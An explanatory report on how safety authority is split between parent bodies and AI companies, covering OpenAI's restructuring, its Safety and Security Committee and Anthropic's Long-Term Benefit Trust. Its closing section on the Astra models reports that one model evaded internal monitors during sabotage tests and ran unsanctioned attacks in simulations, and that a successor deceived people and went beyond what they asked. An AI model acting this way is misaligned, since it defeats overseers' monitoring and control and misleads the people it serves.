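# Where Safety Authority Should Sit Between a Parent Foundation and Its Commercial Subsidiary

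## How a foundation controls a company, and what safety authority consists of

A parent foundation is a nonprofit or foundation that controls a company through its shares or voting rights. That company, called the operating company, builds, tests and sells the product. Danish drug makers, German engineering firms and OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, all have some version of this arrangement, and many hospital groups have a similar one. The foundation usually has a mission that its founders put ahead of profit. When the product can hurt people, someone must decide whether it is safe enough to sell, and the foundation and the company may disagree.

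### Boards, shares and duties

A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no owners to distribute the profits to. Its founding document states its purpose, and its board of directors has final legal authority over how the organisation pursues that purpose. A company's board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board.

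A company is a subsidiary when another organisation controls it, usually by holding enough votes to choose its directors. It remains a separate legal body with its own contracts, debts and board, so the parent's directors cannot give its engineers orders directly. They must use the powers that the law and the governing documents give them. The most basic is appointment power, the right to choose and remove the subsidiary's directors. A parent may also hold an approval right, which requires its consent for a specified kind of decision. Refusing that consent is a veto. When the subsidiary's governing documents keep a decision for the parent, lawyers call this a reserved power.

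A company can issue one class of shares with most of the claim on profits but few votes, and another with most of the votes but almost no claim on profits. A foundation that holds the voting class can therefore keep choosing the board long after outside investors own most of the company's value.

Directors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for somebody else's benefit. In an ordinary American company, they must serve the company and its shareholders, while in a nonprofit they must serve its stated purpose and the public that the purpose serves. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A shared director sits on the boards of both the parent and the operating company and owes duties to both. A parent-only director sits on the parent's board and has no vote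 on the company's.

A nonprofit often owns a business because its mission costs more than donors will give. It cannot sell shares in itself, but a company it controls can sell shares to investors and use them to pay staff. Ownership can also fund the mission directly. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that the better the company does, the more the nonprofit's shares are worth and the more it has for philanthropy. An owner also has a say in how the company makes its product, which a charity that only gives grants does not have. Many European foundations, by contrast, became owners because a founder gave them an already successful company to keep it independent after his death.

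### The powers to decide, to know and to enforce

Safety authority is the combined power to make decisions on safety matters, obtain the information needed to make them, and enforce them. A body that seems to have control may have only some of these powers, as the following hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a foundation controls a company that makes an AI model for chemists. On Monday, the company's testers discover that the model gives real help with making a banned poison when asked in a certain style. The company plans to release the model on Friday, but its engineers estimate that a repair will take six weeks.

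If a foundation has only the power to decide, it can veto any release but has no right to see the company's test results. Its directors might receive a two-page summary, written by the company's staff, that mentions no serious problems, and consent to a release they would have vetoed had they seen the tests. The company would have broken no rule by withholding the results.

If the foundation has an observer instead of a veto, the observer may attend the company's board meetings and receive its papers but has no vote. An observer's seat is one form of information right, an enforceable right to receive documents, attend meetings or question staff. The observer reads Monday's test report and argues at Thursday's meeting for the six-week delay. The company's directors hear her out but vote to release on Friday anyway, and the foundation, though fully informed, cannot stop them.

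A foundation with only the power to enforce can dismiss the company's directors at any time, but it has no veto and sees none of the company's papers. It learns of the flaw from a newspaper three weeks after the release and replaces the whole board. By then customers have the model, and if the company let them download it, the new board cannot get it back. The threat of dismissal may have made the old directors more careful, but only to the extent that they expected the foundation to find out.

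Two of the powers together may not be enough. The foundation might read the test report and refuse consent to a release, but the company might still ship the model to two hundred "preview partners" and argue that a preview is not a release. If the foundation can neither dismiss the directors nor go to court, it cannot enforce its refusal.

Real arrangements rarely put all of these powers in one document. A share class may carry the appointment power, a contract may grant the veto, and an agreement with a public official may give the right to attend meetings. OpenAI's arrangement divides the powers in this way.

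### OpenAI from 2015 to the restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help scale its research and deployment. The subsidiary had an unusual "capped-profit" design, in which investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

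In 2024 news came out that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit PBC. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024. She had standing because the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's mission makes its beneficiaries "all of humanity". Her office hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, and worked with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charities that hold assets in that state.

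OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would keep control of it, and OpenAI would remove the profit caps. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in a post that the capped design had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, and that OpenAI was now moving to a structure "where everyone has stock" (quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*).

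The two attorneys general negotiated the terms over the following months, and the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The conditions are set out in two documents, the restructuring agreements. The first is a memorandum of 27 October between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), which contains OpenAI's commitments and the Attorney General's agreement not to object in return. The second is Delaware's Statement of No Objection, which Jennings issued on similar conditions. Her office wanted the safety mission to take priority over the PBC's financial interests, and the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly in the deal, both in money and in access to the technology. The agreements go well beyond a normal change of share structure and include a mission-only clause, which bars the company's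 directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions.

### What the Foundation holds

The Foundation controls the operating company through a special share class, Class N common stock. While it holds that stock, only its board may appoint the company's directors, and its board may also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, describes the right to appoint directors as exclusive but the right to dismiss them as non-exclusive, so someone else may also be able to dismiss a director.

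Class N stock also carries approval rights. The memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the Foundation's prior written approval before the company may:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the charter article that states its mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for Class B stock, including stock it issues to buy another business
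- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm

These rights protect the structure, and none covers product releases. The Foundation's authority over releases comes from its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of its board that oversees safety across OpenAI. The SSC holds a right to approve releases under a separate contract with the company.

The Foundation's share of the equity is much smaller than its share of control. At closing it held 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*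 cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. The Foundation's appointment power depends on the Class N stock and would be the same whether it held 10% or 60% of the equity.

The sums have grown since. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces its account. The Foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. Almost all of the parent's wealth is now its stake in the company it oversees.

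### Who sits on which board

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements keep the eighth, SSC chair Zico Kolter, off the company's board, but he attends its meetings as an observer. The Foundation later appointed two bank chiefs, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported the appointments on 22 July, ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027. On 9 September the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, would join its board and the SSC, with only an observer's seat at the company. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

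That made eleven Foundation directors, nine of them shared and two parent-only. OpenAI had announced no further change by early December 2026.

| Foundation director | Background | Place on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Software executive, chair of both boards | Director |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
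| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former Sony executive | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder of Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist, chair of the SSC | Observer |
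| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher, member of the SSC | Observer |

OpenAI describes every director on its June list except Altman as independent. For the company's board, the California memorandum defines independent directors as people who are not employees or managers and who have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. A person can meet that test and still sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards, so having independent directors does not necessarily make the two boards independent of each other.

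It is unclear whether Christiano's appointment meets California's requirement for a second parent-only director. Both agreements set a one-year deadline, which fell in late October 2026. The Delaware Department of Justice asked for at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, and with Christiano's appointment there are two. California's agreement calls for "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director who was already in place in October 2025, one of the shared directors should have given up a company seat, and OpenAI has announced no such move. If it means anyone on the Foundation's board at the deadline, Christiano counts. OpenAI's description, in which a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, fits the stricter reading a little better. Moving an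 existing director would have reduced the number of shared directors by one, whereas adding Christiano left it unchanged.

### Three other arrangements

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a PBC with no parent company. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special class of shares with which it can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust controls board seats much as the OpenAI Foundation does, but it has no large stake in the profits.

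Many American hospitals are nonprofits that belong to a larger nonprofit system. A nonprofit hospital has no shares, so the parent typically controls it as its sole "member", a legal position much like that of a sole shareholder. The parent typically keeps reserved powers over matters such as budgets, while the hospital's own board often remains responsible for the quality of care.

A foundation-owned company is a business controlled by a foundation, a form common in Denmark and Germany. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about three quarters of the votes but little more than a quarter of the capital. Some of these foundations have owned their companies for generations, far longer than any AI developer has existed.

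## The power to appoint and remove directors

A parent's appointment power can include electing the operating company's directors when terms end, removing them early, filling vacancies, and setting the number of seats. Some parents hold only some of these powers. A parent that can elect directors but needs someone else's consent to remove them is much weaker than one that can do both alone. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both rely heavily on appointment power, and there is a reasonable argument that a parent needs no other power.

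### What a controlling shareholder cannot order

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of" its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders vote on matters such as the election of directors, mergers and amendments to the charter, but not normally on product releases. A parent that holds all the votes can therefore replace the directors who decide on a release, but its own resolution to delay the release would not be binding.

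The parent also cannot simply instruct the directors it has chosen, because a director owes her duties to the company and all its shareholders, whoever put her on the board. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced a related limit in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), when it rejected a shareholder's proposed bylaw that would have required the board to reimburse certain election expenses. The bylaw could have forced directors to pay even where their duties required them to refuse. Directors of a wholly owned subsidiary, by contrast, must manage it in the interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders, as the same court held in *Anadarko v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988). That rule does not cover OpenAI Group or Anthropic, because both have outside shareholders.

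In the earlier example, the company's testers find on Monday that its chemistry model helps with making a banned poison. If the foundation has only appointment power and hears of this on Tuesday, it could remove the directors on Wednesday and name new ones, because Delaware law usually lets a majority shareholder act by written consent, without a meeting. The new directors must then meet, read the tests and reach their own judgment, because they cannot properly promise the foundation their votes in advance. If they decide to delay the release, they have to instruct the chief executive to do so. If he refuses, they have to dismiss him and find a replacement whom the engineers will follow, all before the release on Friday.

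### The argument that removal is enough

The argument for relying on appointment power is that a parent should rarely have to remove anyone. Directors want to keep their seats, so if they expect the parent to discover a breach of the safety mission and dismiss them for it, they will avoid the breach. The company will then behave much as it would if the parent had to consent to each release, but the parent needs no staff to review models and does not delay the many harmless releases. It has to judge people, which a part-time board may do better than it judges test results.

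This power works only if directors fear removal, the parent learns of breaches, and removal is easy enough for the threat to be believable. A parent could rely less on fear if it chose directors who share its view of the mission. But people change their minds once they are on a board, and they rely on the company's managers for most of what they know. The parent therefore still needs a way to find out when an appointment has gone wrong, and a practical way to correct it.

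### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit's board governed the for-profit subsidiary directly at the time, so it was dismissing an executive, whereas the Foundation today would be replacing the directors of a separate company. The dismissal is still the closest the argument has come to a real test at an AI developer.

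Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned from the company the same evening. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had dismissed him, lost their seats.

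Altman knew that the board could dismiss him, but if the directors' account is right, the threat did not make him candid. Former directors testified in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk had brought against OpenAI, that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026). WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI, found a breakdown in trust. It concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman also had less to fear from dismissal than an ordinary employee, because within three days another company was willing to hire him and most of his staff. Outside directors may care more about their reputations than about their seats, and a public dismissal over safety could hurt them badly, but many also have full careers elsewhere and would lose little by leaving quietly.

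The board was slow to learn what it needed to know. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Much of the information that led them to act came from executives who chose to share it. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's suit that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, and that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Without them, the board would have had a much weaker case. Sutskever also testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. So even a director who thought he knew enough could not act until the board's membership had changed.

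The directors gave way because of the likely consequences of holding to their decision. A sale of employees' shares was pending at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost the staff a great deal of money. If nearly everyone had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have kept legal control over a company with hardly any researchers, while the same people built the same technology for an employer with no duty to OpenAI's mission. That seems unlikely to have made anyone safer.

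The directors did win some concessions. Altman returned without a board seat, which he regained only in March 2024, and he accepted an investigation. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on the board. Defenders of appointment power can also fairly reply that this board used it badly. It gave the staff almost no reasons and gave Microsoft, the company's largest investor, almost no warning. Sutskever himself said in his deposition that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff. But Microsoft's offer and the employees' financial interest did not depend on how well the directors explained themselves, and a future board would have to reckon with both.

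Replacing a company director usually attracts less attention than dismissing a famous chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation could decline to reappoint one person at the end of a term, and few engineers would resign over it. But this is slow, and one new director on a large board may change nothing. If the Foundation replaced most of the board over a disputed release, investors would notice, and a 10% fall from the value of its stake at the end of 2025 would cost it about $14 billion. Most of the people deciding would also be voting on their own seats on the company's board.

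### When removal is worth its price

A small calculation shows why the cost matters so much. Let *L* be the harm from a breach, *p* the probability that removing the directors puts it right, and *C* the cost of removing them, all in the same units. The expected benefit of removal is *pL*. Removal therefore pays only when *pL* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*L* > *C*/*p*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and *C* is 20. The parent should then act only on breaches that do more than 40 units of harm, and directors who can do the same calculation know that anything up to 40 will go unpunished. If a veto has the same *p* but a *C* of 1, it is worth using on every breach above 2. A parent with a veto would therefore act on breaches between 2 and 40 that a parent with only appointment power would sensibly ignore. These numbers are illustrative, and other assumptions would change the threshold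 substantially.

| What the parent does | Chance of success | Net cost | Smallest harm worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the directors | 0.5 | 20 | Above 40 |
| Removes them after customers have downloaded the model | 0.05 | 20 | Above 400 |
| Removes them, and values the warning to later directors at 10 | 0.5 | 10 | Above 20 |
| Refuses consent to the release | 0.5 | 1 | Above 2 |

The second row is the most worrying for AI, because once customers have their own copies of a model, removing directors does little except punish them. The third row is the best case for appointment power. A parent that expects to deal with many directors over many years may dismiss one board, even if doing so leaves the parent worse off, so that the next board takes it seriously.

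All four rows assume that the parent knows about the breach, but a director has to allow for the chance that it never finds out. If she values her seat at 8 and there is a one-in-four chance of discovery and dismissal, her expected loss is 2. She will therefore be tempted by any breach worth more than 2 to her, even one far above the parent's threshold.

The weakest number in the example is the 1 assigned to the damage a veto does. If staff and investors badly want a release, a parent that refuses it may face the same threats to leave that OpenAI's board faced. Still, a refusal leaves everyone in their jobs, and the company can come back with a safer model the next month. A veto probably does much less damage than a purge usually, though perhaps not twenty times less.

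### The share that Anthropic's trust holds

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust relies almost entirely on appointment power. Anthropic established this power by amending its charter at the close of its Series C funding round in 2023. The amendment created a class of stock, Class T, that only the trust may hold, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The trust is a "purpose trust", meaning it serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. At first it could elect one of the company's five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached certain milestones.

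The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither Anthropic's managers nor its investors formally choose them. They hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted in July when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined. The other trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that its last occupant, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company while he was a trustee, but a trustee who might want an executive job has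 a reason to stay on good terms with the executives, even without owning shares.

The trust reached its board majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and so had filled four of the seven seats. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May. The trust still had the legal right to a majority, but *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors the trust had chosen, Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, and three whom stockholders had elected, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over a dangerous release that summer, Dario Amodei could have decided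 the matter himself.

### The founders' vote and the seventh seat

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
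| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors, with no general vote | None |

Class F and Class T consist of one share each. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust does not pick, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. If no majority of the co-founders agrees, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in the company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Class T has no expiry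 date.

Anthropic states on the cover of the filing that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the directors who make up the majority. The qualifier "generally" is important because the trust directly elects only three directors. The other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports these details and quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, who doubts that the trust could remove a majority.

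If the trustees learn that the board is about to approve a release they think reckless, they can replace their three directors with three who will vote against it. If the founders' three directors vote in favour, the seventh director decides. If she also favours the release, the trust can remove her only if the nominating committee agrees. In terms of the earlier example, *p* is low unless the seventh director already sides with the trust.

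Nasdaq's rules make this worse. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's power over the board therefore gives Anthropic the legal basis to let an executive help decide who fills the seat the trust needs for a working majority.

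### What the trust hears and what it cannot stop

The company must notify the trust before certain actions, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy also had managers send the trustees their reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both from the trust's side of the board. On paper, the trust is better placed to learn of a problem than OpenAI's directors were in 2023.

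The trustees have much less power to act on what they hear. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives Class T no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally and denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees can advise the company's leaders on a release, and they can ask the directors they elected to oppose it. Gadinis likewise told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors' decisions have to go to the effort of removing those directors.

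The filing is better evidence of the powers the trust's share carries than press reports, some of which make those powers sound greater. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article from a few days before the filing, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That may refer to what its directors can do when they hold a majority, or to changes in the trust's own stock, neither of which amounts to a veto over a model. On stock changes, the charter that loops examined required the trust's consent before anyone could convert Class T shares into ordinary ones.

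### Who can take the power away

The power to appoint directors is weaker if the people under supervision can cancel it. Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and defended this as a safeguard for an experiment that might go wrong. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave this arrangement as its main reason for suspicion and argued that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. "Powerless" overstates it, since the trust has appointed directors and a supermajority is hard to assemble. But outsiders could not check how hard, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. A legal paper that Fortune covered in June 2026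 still judged Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's, though it concluded that neither had resolved the conflict between mission and profit. It identified the investors' power to terminate the trust as the key difference between the two.

The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors cannot reach a majority without the founders and could no longer end the trust alone by an ordinary count of votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as their share lasts and the trust to take over after that. However, he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

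By then the trust may find it harder to change directors quickly. After the founders' share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reported. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove members of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, and a disagreement about the risks of a model would probably not count. A charter can override that default, so the trust's ability to act quickly will depend on how much of its right to remove Class T directors survives the change.

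OpenAI's Foundation is more secure in this respect, because only its own board can decide to give up its Class N stock. But its predecessor lost the 2023 confrontation to a chief executive and staff who had no vote and could only threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, a similar alliance at Anthropic could defeat the trust by voting.

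## The power to approve or stop a release

A parent with an approval right can stop a release without removing anyone from a board. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) holds such a right over the company's releases, and Anthropic's trust does not. But an approval right can be strong or nearly worthless depending on its terms, and OpenAI has published few of the terms of the SSC's right.

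### The terms of an approval right

Anyone drafting an approval right has to decide which decisions it covers, who must ask for consent, how long the holder has to answer, what happens if the holder doesn't answer, and whether the holder can order the company to act or only refuse consent.

In the earlier example, the company avoided the foundation's veto by shipping its chemistry model as a preview instead of a release. The drafters could prevent this by extending the veto to "all safety matters", but the two sides would then argue about what counts as a safety matter. If the company's managers settle that argument, they also decide when the foundation can use its veto.

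The drafters should also make a named person responsible for requesting approval. If the contract only makes a release "subject to approval", the product manager and the lawyers may each assume that the other has asked. The foundation needs a deadline for its answer, because without one it can block a product by never replying. The deadline has to suit the people who answer, since directors with other jobs who get only 48 hours will probably approve things they have not read.

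Whether a committee's silence counts as consent or refusal can matter even more. Suppose a part-time committee finishes its review before the planned release date in 60% of cases, and finds the flaw in 80% of the flawed models it reviews. If silence counts as consent, the committee stops 48% of flawed releases (0.6 × 0.8), and the other 52% go out on the planned date. If silence counts as refusal, the company must also hold back the 40% of models still under review, so only 12% of flawed models go out on the planned date, but 40% of harmless models are delayed too.

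A holder that can only refuse a release has to wait for the company to propose one. It can keep the chemistry model off the market, but it cannot order the six-week repair or make the company withdraw a model that customers already use.

### What OpenAI agreed to

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as members. Altman left the committee that year. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, bringing it to five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board.

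Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit, not the company. It also requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the SSC may require mitigation measures, including halting the release of "models or AI systems", even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit release.

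OpenAI's internal Preparedness Framework sets risk thresholds that grade models by how dangerous their abilities are, and it matches safeguards to each grade. According to the blogger Goryachev, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and management decides what to do, with the SSC overseeing. Paragraph 11 lets the SSC halt a model that breaks no rule, so managers cannot answer its objection just by pointing out that the model passed.

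The same memorandum gives the Foundation approval rights over six structural acts, such as selling the company or changing its mission, and these rights are worded much more tightly.

| Term | Foundation's right over six structural acts | SSC's right over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | A closed list | Company actions "relating to safety and security", with no public definition |
| Who must ask | The company | Not public |
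| Time to answer | No stated deadline; for some acts the Foundation must first give California 21 days' notice | Not public |
| Effect of silence | Refusal, because the company needs prior written approval | Not public |
| Power to order action | None | Yes, the SSC can require mitigation measures |

The word "effective" could mean that the right must work in practice, or that the SSC has something close to an approval right without the formal requirement of consent. The memorandum ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI described that practice in 2024, saying that company leaders brief the SSC on "major model releases" and that the SSC, along with the full board, can delay a launch. A power to delay is weaker than a requirement of consent, because the launch goes ahead if the SSC does nothing. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter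 said that the committee could "request delays" until the company had met certain mitigations. Paragraph 11 uses the stronger verb "require". The contract would presumably settle which description is right.

That contract is not public, and neither is the written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the SSC's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval. The campaign cites OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon as a decision that the SSC may or may not have reviewed. But OpenAI must promptly give the California Attorney General's office the unpublished contract and any material amendment to it, and the Foundation must notify the Attorney General before it materially changes the SSC's authority.

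### How the committee has used its right

In the interview that Fortune carried in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He had to answer under oath on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

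The delays that came from questions are at least as informative as the two formal requests. If the company could launch whenever the SSC had not objected, a request for more data would not normally delay a launch. Kolter's account suggests that in practice the company waits for the committee to finish, so the committee's silence has the same effect as a refusal, whatever the contract provides. It also suggests that the committee can slow a release by asking a question, which is much easier for it than issuing a refusal.

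The testimony establishes that the right has some force, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted, or what the company changed in response. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for short delays that did the company little harm. A refusal that managers badly wanted to overturn would be a better test, but there is no public record of one.

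### Astra and the model OpenAI withheld

The release of GPT-6 Astra seemed to be the kind of decision the SSC exists for. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Given suitable tools and access, a model at the Critical level can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing every stage. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and the company released it two days after confirming the rating.

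The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had last updated in April 2025, set no safeguards for the Critical level and left them for a later update. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for giving Astra that rating before making the update, and for improvising the safeguards. The SSC's power to halt a release that the thresholds permit matters most when, as here, the thresholds give the committee very little to apply.

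The evidence on Astra's safety was also mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and much harder to trick into misuse. It also reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. A committee with a duty to the mission alone might reasonably have accepted the release or asked for another month of testing.

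There seems to be no public record of how the SSC handled the Astra release. The committee does not appear in OpenAI's safety overview. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, says the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra but does not report that it approved Astra. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's safety approach. Christiano wrote on joining the SSC that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). By that standard, outsiders cannot yet judge the committee's handling of Astra.

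At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deceive people and to go beyond what they asked for. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who explained to journalists that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and making it persistent enough to finish. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Neither account mentions a role for the SSC.

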